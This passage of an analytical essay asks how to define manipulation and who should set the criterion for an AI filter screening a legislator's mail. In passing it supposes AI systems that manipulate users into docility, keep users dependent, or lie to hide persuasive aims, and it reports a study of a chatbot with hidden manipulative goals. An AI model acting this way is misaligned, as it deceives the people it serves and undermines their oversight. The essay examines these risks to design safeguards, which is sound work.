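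But indifference to one outcome doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other respects. Harms argues that an AI could be indifferent to whether people shut it down and still manipulate them into being docile, because docile people interfere less with its other plans. Similarly, a filter might have no preference about nuclear power but prefer that the legislator keep using the filter, and so deliver letters that confirm what the legislator already thinks.

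### Judging information by its value to the reader

Another suggestion, from the discussion beneath Armstrong's *How much can value learning be disentangled*, is that an AI could share the facts with the highest value of information for the user. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to choose once they have it. The AI could estimate this from a rough model of the user's beliefs and preferences. It would then aim to be useful to the user without trying to produce a particular state of mind in them.

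The suggestion is attractive for the legislator's office because it measures usefulness by the legislator's own goals. But another participant in the discussion used an example from statistics to show that true information can make a decision worse. In a version adapted to the nuclear bill, the legislator thinks that extending the licences would bring a net benefit of 2 (in billions of pounds, say) and that closing the plants would bring 1. The real benefits are only about 0.67 and 0.5, but the legislator still favours the better option, the extension.

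Now an opponent sends a thorough and accurate account of what the extension would cost. The legislator correctly lowers their estimate for the extension from 2 to 0.67. They have learned nothing about closure, which they still value at 1, so they switch to the worse option. The participant who gave the original example would call this a form of manipulation if the opponent did it on purpose.

The letter looked worth reading to the legislator, because people can't expect free information to make their choices worse. Only someone who already knew the real value of both options could see that the letter would mislead. To catch such letters, a filter would need its own answer to the question the legislator is trying to decide. The filter would do better to deliver the letter and look for equally good information about closure.

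The measure also makes the opposite error of treating legitimate messages as manipulation. Telling someone a truth that only makes them sadder usually isn't manipulation, even though it doesn't help them make decisions. A constituent's letter about a relative who died in an accident at a plant may add nothing to what the legislator knows about safety, but few people would want a filter to hold it back.

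### Explanation and manipulation

Armstrong doubts that anyone can define manipulation without drawing on human values. A well-meaning AI informing somebody less intelligent than itself will simplify, leave out details that are irrelevant or arguably relevant, and emphasise whatever helps the person understand. A clever manipulator does all of this too. Armstrong adds that even an AI that tells the whole truth can manipulate people by choosing the order in which it presents the facts.

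The only difference Armstrong can find is whether the person ends up with a better understanding. That is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for it means rewarding it for producing a certain state of mind.

A commenter replied that this would make every teacher a manipulator, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He claimed that "we have to use part of our values" to make the distinction, not that making it is impossible. In his experience, greater understanding also tends to change people's values, for example by making them more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He welcomes these changes but can see why people with different values might not.

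The commenter then suggested defining explanation instead of manipulation. In computer security, a whitelist, which rejects everything not on it, is typically more secure than a blacklist, which accepts everything not on it. Similarly, an AI restricted to giving explanations that meet a definition of good explanation would not need a complete list of manipulative tricks. Armstrong agreed that explanation is probably definable but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" is.

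The whitelist's effect depends heavily on whether it covers the filter's words or the senders'. The legislator could reasonably require the filter's own summaries to follow a strict pattern, such as the letter's main claim, reasons and sources, in the sender's order. Applying the same requirement to incoming mail would mean rejecting by default anything that isn't a good explanation. The industry group's AI could easily write such an explanation, but the parent's message (message 2) would probably be rejected because it describes an evacuation without explaining anything.

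Armstrong doesn't think the situation is hopeless. He thinks designers can ban particular manipulative practices, which helps most when the AI isn't too capable. An AI whose values are close to ours would also have less need to manipulate us. He accepts that a definition of manipulation might need only some human values. Like a list of unacceptable threats, it need not include a view on nuclear power.

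### Whether there is anything to define

Byrnes goes further than Armstrong and suspects that manipulation has no robust definition, or none that would help build safe AI. He thinks the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's desires come from an inner self that nothing else causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the act seems to come from Bob's will and not from Ahmed's. But desires always have causes, such as biology, upbringing and conversation. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict how those causes work, the less sense it makes to ask whether a person's choice is really their own.

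He adds that the word "manipulation" partly expresses disapproval, and that people who are good at changing others' desires usually call what they do inspiration or leadership. An AI that aimed both to avoid manipulation and to achieve some goal might likewise shift people's norms gradually while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a real concept of non-manipulation probably exists. He suggests that general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones and handing each to a part of itself. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the parts working on others. A mind in which this happened all the time would not be very intelligent, so any successful general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and there may be a natural way that most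 of them arrive at. Wentworth admits the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives no hint of what the solution is.

Byrnes responded that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out remembers that they also want to look nice, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but thought they usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

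Wentworth may well be right about minds, but it is unclear how much his argument would help a filter. The parts of a single mind serve one overall purpose, and a part that takes over another works against that purpose. The legislator and the industry group share no such purpose. They disagree about what energy policy is for, so a solution that works within a mind might not show where a lobbyist's legitimate influence ends.

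Byrnes's doubts don't rule out a useful filter either. He wants a definition that would hold up against an AI far more intelligent than people, but several commenters thought human judgement would be good enough for less demanding purposes. One proposed replacing "manipulation" with the idea of a legitimate change of mind. Roughly, a change is legitimate if people would trust their later opinion over their present one. Most people would trust the opinion they would hold after reading both sides of a debate, but not the one they would hold when drunk. Many refuse heroin even though they know they would want more afterwards. The commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values, but a legislator could start by listing the changes they would and wouldn't trust.

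### Whether this standard takes sides

The standard's wording is more neutral than its application. It doesn't mention nuclear power, and it protects legislators whether they would end up supporting or opposing the bill. The standard also respects the principal more than the content and harm criteria do, because nobody else's opinion of the right answer is supposed to matter.

Suppose the AI predicts that the legislator would support the bill after full reflection. An effective letter then moves the legislator away from that conclusion if it opposes the bill, and toward it if it supports the bill. A filter that applied the standard literally would fail any swap test, because it would hold back every persuasive letter against the bill, including the honest ones, and deliver every persuasive letter for it.

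The setter could respond that idealised deliberation includes hearing the losing side. The filter should then test whether a letter would spoil the deliberation, not whether it favours the predicted result. This test is clearly better, but the setter must now say what spoils deliberation, which raises the same questions about relevance and proportion that made methods hard to judge.

Somebody also has to decide what the idealised reflection includes. The ideal legislator might read accident statistics or spend a week with families who had to leave their homes, and these could change the legislator's mind in opposite directions. Byrnes asks whether reflection has a well-defined result at all, whether a person with infinite time would go mad, and how many people would arrive at true beliefs.

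The setter must even decide which version of the person to start from. Armstrong imagines a valet who brings family photo albums to an ageing billionaire who is deciding which grandnephews to favour in his will. The billionaire won't get through all the albums, so the valet can sway him by choosing which pictures go on top. A representative selection seems fair. But suppose the billionaire is growing senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, though he badly misremembers what he was like then. The valet could serve the present man, the past man or the man he believes he was.

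Christiano, commenting on the post, argued for using the person's present wishes as the standard. He thought the AI should change people's values only in ways they currently want, so that they are no worse off than with "normal reflection". Dai replied that those wishes change over time. If the AI makes a small mistake about how someone wants to develop, that person's next wishes will contain the mistake, and the errors could compound. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, which leaves much of the choice to the AI. Christiano was less worried. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries had done more to alter people's values without their endorsement than AI will.

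One way to depend less on a single path of reflection is to consult many. A commenter on Byrnes's post outlines, with low confidence, an idea from the Alignment Research Center's theory team. The AI imagines the person's long-term future selves under each action it might take, and acts only if those selves on the whole approve. It would not show an advertisement so persuasive that everyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips, because the selves who never saw it would be horrified.

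The commenter also shows that the method stops being neutral when someone has to decide how much weight to give each of a person's possible future selves. Suppose one experience would make someone care one unit more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs. If the selves who have had the experience and those who haven't count equally, the person should care half a unit more about cats. If the experience is strange and unlikely, few of the imagined selves have it, and the shift should be closer to zero. For the legislator, the experience might be reading message 4. Whoever sets the weight of the selves who have read it decides how far the legislator's ideal opinion moves towards closing the plants.

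Different people may also reach different conclusions on reflection, so the same filter could deliver a letter to one legislator and flag it for another. This can happen without bias because the standard is personal, but it makes bias hard to detect. An auditor can check a statistic against official records, but no one can observe what a legislator would have concluded after unlimited reflection. If a developer who favours nuclear power trained the AI to predict that most people would come to support it, each prediction might look plausible.

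The legislator would find it hard to object, because if they disagree with the AI's prediction, the AI can reply that somebody has manipulated them. Christiano proposed a check that relies less on prediction, in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says that it wants the user to believe something, the user can tell it to stop. To hide such an aim, it would have to lie, and further questions would force it to tell more lies. Dai replied that a perfectly honest AI could still have a biased view of moral philosophy. It might overrate certain kinds of argument and present them so clearly that the user is convinced of something wrong without noticing any deception.

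The legislator could instead use their actual later judgment as the standard. Christiano imagines a future in which some senders put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and lose out if the reader later judges the message harmful. An office could use the same kind of later judgment by keeping every letter the filter holds back and showing the legislator a random sample after a month, along with the replies from the other side. The legislator would say which letters they were glad to have missed. A month is a poor substitute for ideal conditions, and the verdicts would come after the vote on the bill, but they would be the legislator's own, and an auditor could count them.

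## How to decide who sets the criterion and what the filter may do

If the legislator reviews withheld letters a month later, whoever set the filter's criterion has already decided which letters the legislator saw before voting. This gives the setter a lot of power, even if the filter never delivers a false sentence.

### What a filter can do with true studies

Suppose ten accurate, independent studies examine whether the plants can run safely for another 20 years. Five double the odds that they can, and five halve them. A legislator who starts at even odds and reads all ten ends at even odds, since 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1. If the filter hides three of the five unfavourable studies, a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the seven that remain, but the legislator would now put the odds that the plants are safe at 2⁵ × (1/2)² = 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

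Knowing the filter's rule lets the legislator correct for it, but how well depends on what exactly they know.

| What the legislator knows | Odds after reading the seven studies | Probability that the plants are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they assume that only seven studies exist | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| There is an even chance that the filter hides 60 per cent of unfavourable studies at random | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
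| The filter certainly does this | 1.07 to 1 | 52% |
| Exactly three unfavourable studies are missing | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The third row works as follows. A study that doubles the odds is right two times in three. If the plants are safe, nine typical studies include six favourable ones and three unfavourable ones. The filter delivers all six favourable studies and, on average, 1.2 of the unfavourable ones, so 83 per cent of what arrives is favourable. If the plants are unsafe, it delivers all three favourable studies and, on average, 2.4 of the six unfavourable ones, so 56 per cent is favourable. A favourable study should therefore multiply the legislator's odds by only 1.5, while an unfavourable one should divide them by 2.67. Together, five favourable studies and two unfavourable ones should multiply the odds by 1.07.

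This correction is right on average but can fail in a particular case. The filter has an 8 per cent chance of hiding all five unfavourable studies, and a legislator who applies the same correction will then end at 88 per cent. Unfounded suspicion also leads to error. If the filter is honest and only seven studies exist, a legislator who applies the correction will stop at 52 per cent when the evidence supports 89.

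The correction is hardest when the rule refers to quality, as when a setter says that the filter removes "unreliable" studies. The correct figure is 89 per cent if the three missing studies were worthless and 50 per cent if they were sound. The legislator can't tell which without reading them or trusting the setter's judgement.

### Developers

An office that buys an AI filter will usually inherit part of its criterion from the company that trained the model. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec (2025). Its assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints as steering. A model that hid the three studies on its own initiative would break this rule. The assistant should also ignore instructions inside quoted documents by default, so the filter shouldn't let a letter through just because the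 letter contains an instruction to do so.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies, although the user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, outside customisation must not make the model leave out information in ways that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A legislator who sorts mail with ChatGPT should therefore have better protection than one whose office buys a filter from another company. OpenAI expects companies that restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors, but customers won't leave over a fault they don't notice.

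OpenAI also forbids its models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, but allows a persuasive speech for a general audience. The industry group behind message 3 could probably get a model to write a general case for the bill, but not a letter that plays on this legislator's insecurities. The rule applies to any political cause, so as written it passes a swap test. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither announcement mentions a change to the rules on steering or political manipulation.

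Other parts of the Model Spec require a viewpoint judgement. The assistant should give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, which would leave little room for message 4. It should also not stay neutral on questions such as whether slavery should be legal. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI argued that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding a very broad range of moral questions. Its models follow a chain of command instead. But OpenAI is at the top of that chain, so it still decides the moral questions that its highest rules cover.

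Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Askell and Carlsmith reason in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Their test for manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If it wouldn't be, something has probably gone wrong.

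The disclosure test is attractive for a filter because it doesn't depend on who is right about reactors. Most setters would readily admit to removing fake invoices, but few would want to tell the legislator, "We hid three sound studies because they might have changed your mind." But a setter who is sure of being right may be comfortable disclosing almost anything. Someone convinced that nuclear power is deadly might proudly announce that the filter protects legislators from the industry's studies. Requiring actual disclosure is safer because it lets the legislator decide whether the influence is acceptable.

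Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They accept that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense where errors are severe or where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A political mail filter seems to be such a case, because thousands of senders would like to influence its decisions and an auditor needs a rule to check those decisions against.

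Claude should be even-handed on political topics by default, but businesses that deploy it can change this, as they can with OpenAI's models. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues want Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. This would let outsiders judge how Anthropic applies those terms against a text it didn't write, although human rights law can't settle how frightening an evacuation warning should be.

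The argument for letting developers set the criterion is that they understand the models best and can test it at a scale no legislator's office could match. However, one developer's mistake would affect every office that uses its model. AI companies also buy a lot of electricity, so a developer may have a financial interest in this bill.

### Governments

A government can make rules that bind every company and punish those that break them. Voters and courts can hold it to account, at least in some countries. But it may also have written the bill that the letters are about.

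China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, set an openly viewpoint-based criterion for services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image.

Compliance with a state's criterion can be measured. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which required providers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. This is a sensible way to test for both kinds of error, but the state's own labels determine what counts as an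 error, so a filter can pass the test and still be partisan.

The US government has taken almost the opposite approach, at least in its wording. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. That exception resembles the disclosure test.

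Swapping the political sides would not change the order's neutrality requirement, but it would change the order's example. The order directs developers not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and gives no example from the other side. A company that wants a federal contract could reasonably conclude that one kind of bias is riskier than the other. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's principles into their contracts and to obtain documents such as acceptable use policies and model descriptions. It also called for a way for users to report bad outputs. These measures help anyone checking for bias, whatever their politics. The order doesn't bind Congress, so a legislator's office would have to ask for the same things itself.

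### The legislator and competing filters

The most obvious alternative is to let the legislator choose the criterion. The filter acts on the legislator's behalf, and the legislator has the best claim to decide which influences on their own mind are welcome. A bad choice also affects one office instead of hundreds, and the legislator can reverse it.

The usual objection is that people will set filters that protect what they already believe. In the example of the ten studies, one batch filtered this way moves the legislator from even odds to 8 to 1, and a second moves them to 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. The legislator wrote the rule, so they are better placed than anyone to correct for it. But someone who filters out the other side's studies because they find them tiresome is unlikely to work out the correction.

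This is a good argument against letting the legislator filter letters by their conclusions, but a much weaker one against filtering by the practices they use. A rule against invented deadlines and concealed sponsors doesn't protect any particular belief. The office could also adopt its rules before a contentious bill arrives, delay any changes to them, and let a random share of letters bypass the filter. Each measure limits what a legislator can do when irritated or when a manipulator has persuaded them to block the other side.

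Independent companies could also offer competing filters. In *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021), Fukuyama, Richman and Goel proposed something similar for social media, called "middleware". The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to independent labelling services and decide what to do with labelled posts. If filters compete, no single company controls what every legislator reads, and unhappy customers can switch.

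Competition between filters doesn't ensure that the best one wins. Legislators can easily judge whether a filter is fast and pleasant to use, but not whether it withheld something important, so companies may compete by telling them what they like to hear. Rival filters may also run on the same model and share its mistakes. And each additional company that filters the mail gets to read what constituents write to their representative.

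### Blocking, labelling and showing the other side

The setter's errors do less damage if the filter's powers are less drastic. Suppose the filter wrongly labels the three unfavourable studies "disputed" instead of hiding them, and each then divides the odds by 1.41 (the square root of 2) instead of 2. The legislator ends at 2.8 to 1, or 74 per cent, which is still seriously distorted, but less so than the 89 per cent that blocking produces. The legislator can also open a labelled study and decide that the label is wrong.

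Labels can reduce belief in false claims without removing them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent on average and by 12.9 per cent among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. These reductions are too small for a setter who wants the legislator never to believe a false claim, but they also mean that readers don't simply obey labels, which is reassuring if the setter may be wrong.

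Blocking makes more sense for fraud that nobody defends and for messages that can do harm as soon as someone opens them, such as those containing malicious software. The case for blocking political letters is weak, because a legislator can still think about a manipulative letter that has a good label but can't think about a sound letter that never arrives.

The filter could also show the other side, for example by delivering message 3 with the strongest facts against the extension. It would not have to decide whether the letter is manipulative. This addresses one-sided selection more directly than a warning does, because it supplies the missing facts. But the setter still has to choose the reply, and could pair strong letters from one side with weak answers from the other. The other side of message 4 is also unclear, since it might be the case for keeping the plants open or for closing them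 gradually. The office would also have roughly twice as much to read, so this suits a few influential letters better than all of them.

### An interface that exposes manipulative tactics

The best evidence on warnings during a conversation with an AI comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for everyday advice. The AI had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

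About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each manipulative reply, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

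On a scale from 0 to 100, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. Participants with the interface also rated the AI's intentions lower (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and its advice as more biased. They didn't resist at all in 40.5 per cent of their messages, and they challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. A warning can evidently protect people even if they keep talking to the AI politely.

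The result doesn't transfer easily to a mail filter, because the interface read the tactic from a plan the AI wrote before each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately on 100 replies (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement between a language model and the researchers was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). The legislator's office can't read the plans of the AI that wrote message 3, but it might get access to the plans of its own filter, so the design may be more useful for exposing a setter than for exposing senders.

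Participants talked only to a manipulative AI, so an interface that made them distrust all AI advice would have looked as successful as one that taught them to spot manipulation. The interface may have caused some wider distrust, since participants who had it showed a larger drop in the belief that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart.

### Teaching people to recognise techniques

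Training the legislator to recognise manipulation could reduce the need for a filter. This is often called inoculation, because people see a weakened example of a technique before they meet a real one. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, the videos generally helped viewers to recognise the techniques and to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. In a field test on YouTube with 22,632 people, recognition improved by about 5 per cent.

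Critics suspect that such training mostly makes people more suspicious. Suppose a reader flags 60 of 100 manipulative letters and 30 of 100 legitimate ones, and after training flags 75 of the manipulative ones. Their discernment has improved if they still flag 30 of the legitimate letters, but if they now flag 45, they have only become more likely to flag letters of either kind. A study that measured only the manipulative letters would show the same success in both cases.

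In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) made this criticism of two inoculation games. They reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players had mainly become more likely to call any headline false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) replied with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved discernment without a general shift towards distrust.

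The larger analysis probably deserves more weight, so the worst fear about training seems exaggerated. But training's success depends on test items that somebody has already sorted into reliable and unreliable, and letters such as message 2 are much harder to sort. A legislator trained to notice emotional language may discount the parent's true account of an evacuation, and the test items can't show whether that would be an improvement. Training has one clear advantage over a filter, because the legislator still sees every letter and makes the decision.

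### Why a warning is also an influence

A warning is a message from the setter that changes how the legislator reads someone else's letter. It usually comes before the letter and takes less effort to read. If it makes the legislator more suspicious than the letter deserves, it is manipulative by the same definitions the filter applies to senders.

A warning can also affect letters that don't carry one. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked people which news headlines they would consider sharing. With no warnings, people would have shared 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people would have shared 16.1 per cent of those, but 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without a warning. Readers seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the rest. A filter that labels only the opponents' errors therefore makes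 the supporters' errors more believable, even if all its labels are correct.

Smith and colleagues raise a related worry, that an interface which flags manipulation may implicitly reassure people that it is safe to continue. They cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it.

Whoever sets the criterion can't avoid influencing the legislator, but can make the influence easier to resist. The note "This letter describes an evacuation but doesn't give the chance of one" is easier to resist than the verdict "This letter is manipulative" because the legislator can check it in a minute. The filter could show such a note after the letter instead of before it, and include how often notes of that kind have been wrong. It should also list the letters it has not examined, so that the legislator doesn't mistake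 a missing note for approval.

### Safeguards on the setter

No single safeguard detects every kind of abuse.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | A criterion that openly favours one side, and decisions that break the rules | Uneven application of vague terms |
| Log of withheld messages | Large imbalances and obvious mistakes | A few important letters among hundreds, and letters ranked too low to be read |
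| Appeal | Individual errors that a sender knows about | Errors affecting people who don't know or don't complain |
| Outside audit | A consistent pattern of unequal treatment | Bias that the auditors share, and changes made after the audit |
| Second filter from another setter | Decisions on which the setters disagree | Mistakes that both filters make |

Publishing rules doesn't show that a model follows them, so someone has to test it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well they do. Publication also helps manipulators, who can write letters that stay just inside the rules. This is less of a problem if the rules concern practices such as concealing a sponsor, because a lobbyist who complies by revealing the sponsor has done what the office wanted.

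A log shows the legislator what the filter withheld and why. Even a short log can be useful. In the example of the ten studies, the note "three unfavourable studies withheld" would bring the legislator back to even odds, provided that the missing studies were as good as the others. OpenAI already requires that when a country's laws force its models to leave information out, each response must state what type of information is missing and why. An office could require its filter to do the same for every omission.

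Spot checks of a log are much more reliable at revealing broad bias than at revealing a few targeted deletions. If a filter withholds 300 letters and three of them are sound letters that could have changed the vote, a random sample of 30 has a 73 per cent chance of containing none of the three. The office can improve its chances by first checking letters from known experts and people who have written before, where a targeted deletion would matter most.

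Appeals can find such letters because the senders know what they wrote. But senders can appeal only if the office tells them that their letter didn't get through, and telling them also lets a manipulator try new versions until one does. The industry group has staff who can appeal every decision, while the parent in message 2 may not bother. The office could therefore review some withheld letters that nobody has appealed, and count each side's successful appeals as a share of its withheld letters rather than as a total.

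An outside auditor can run swap tests and compare error rates on real mail, which neither the legislator nor a sender could easily do. The auditor needs the log and permission to return without notice, because a setter can change a filter in minutes. If the setter chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may adopt the setter's view of what counts as manipulation.

A second filter, running continuously, can reduce the number of legitimate letters withheld. Suppose one filter wrongly flags 12 per cent of opponents' 450 legitimate letters and another wrongly flags 4 per cent. The first alone would withhold 54 of them. If the office withholds a letter only when both filters flag it, and their mistakes are independent, it will wrongly withhold about two. But it will also catch less manipulation. If each filter catches 40 of 50 manipulative letters, both will flag about 32 of them.

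The benefit shrinks if the filters make the same mistakes. If all 18 letters that the second filter wrongly flags are among the first filter's 54, the office will lose 18 legitimate letters instead of two. It should choose a second filter that uses a different underlying model and comes from a setter with different interests. For example, one filter might come from a company that supporters of the bill trust and the other from a company that opponents trust. A member of staff should then start by reading the letters on which the filters disagree.
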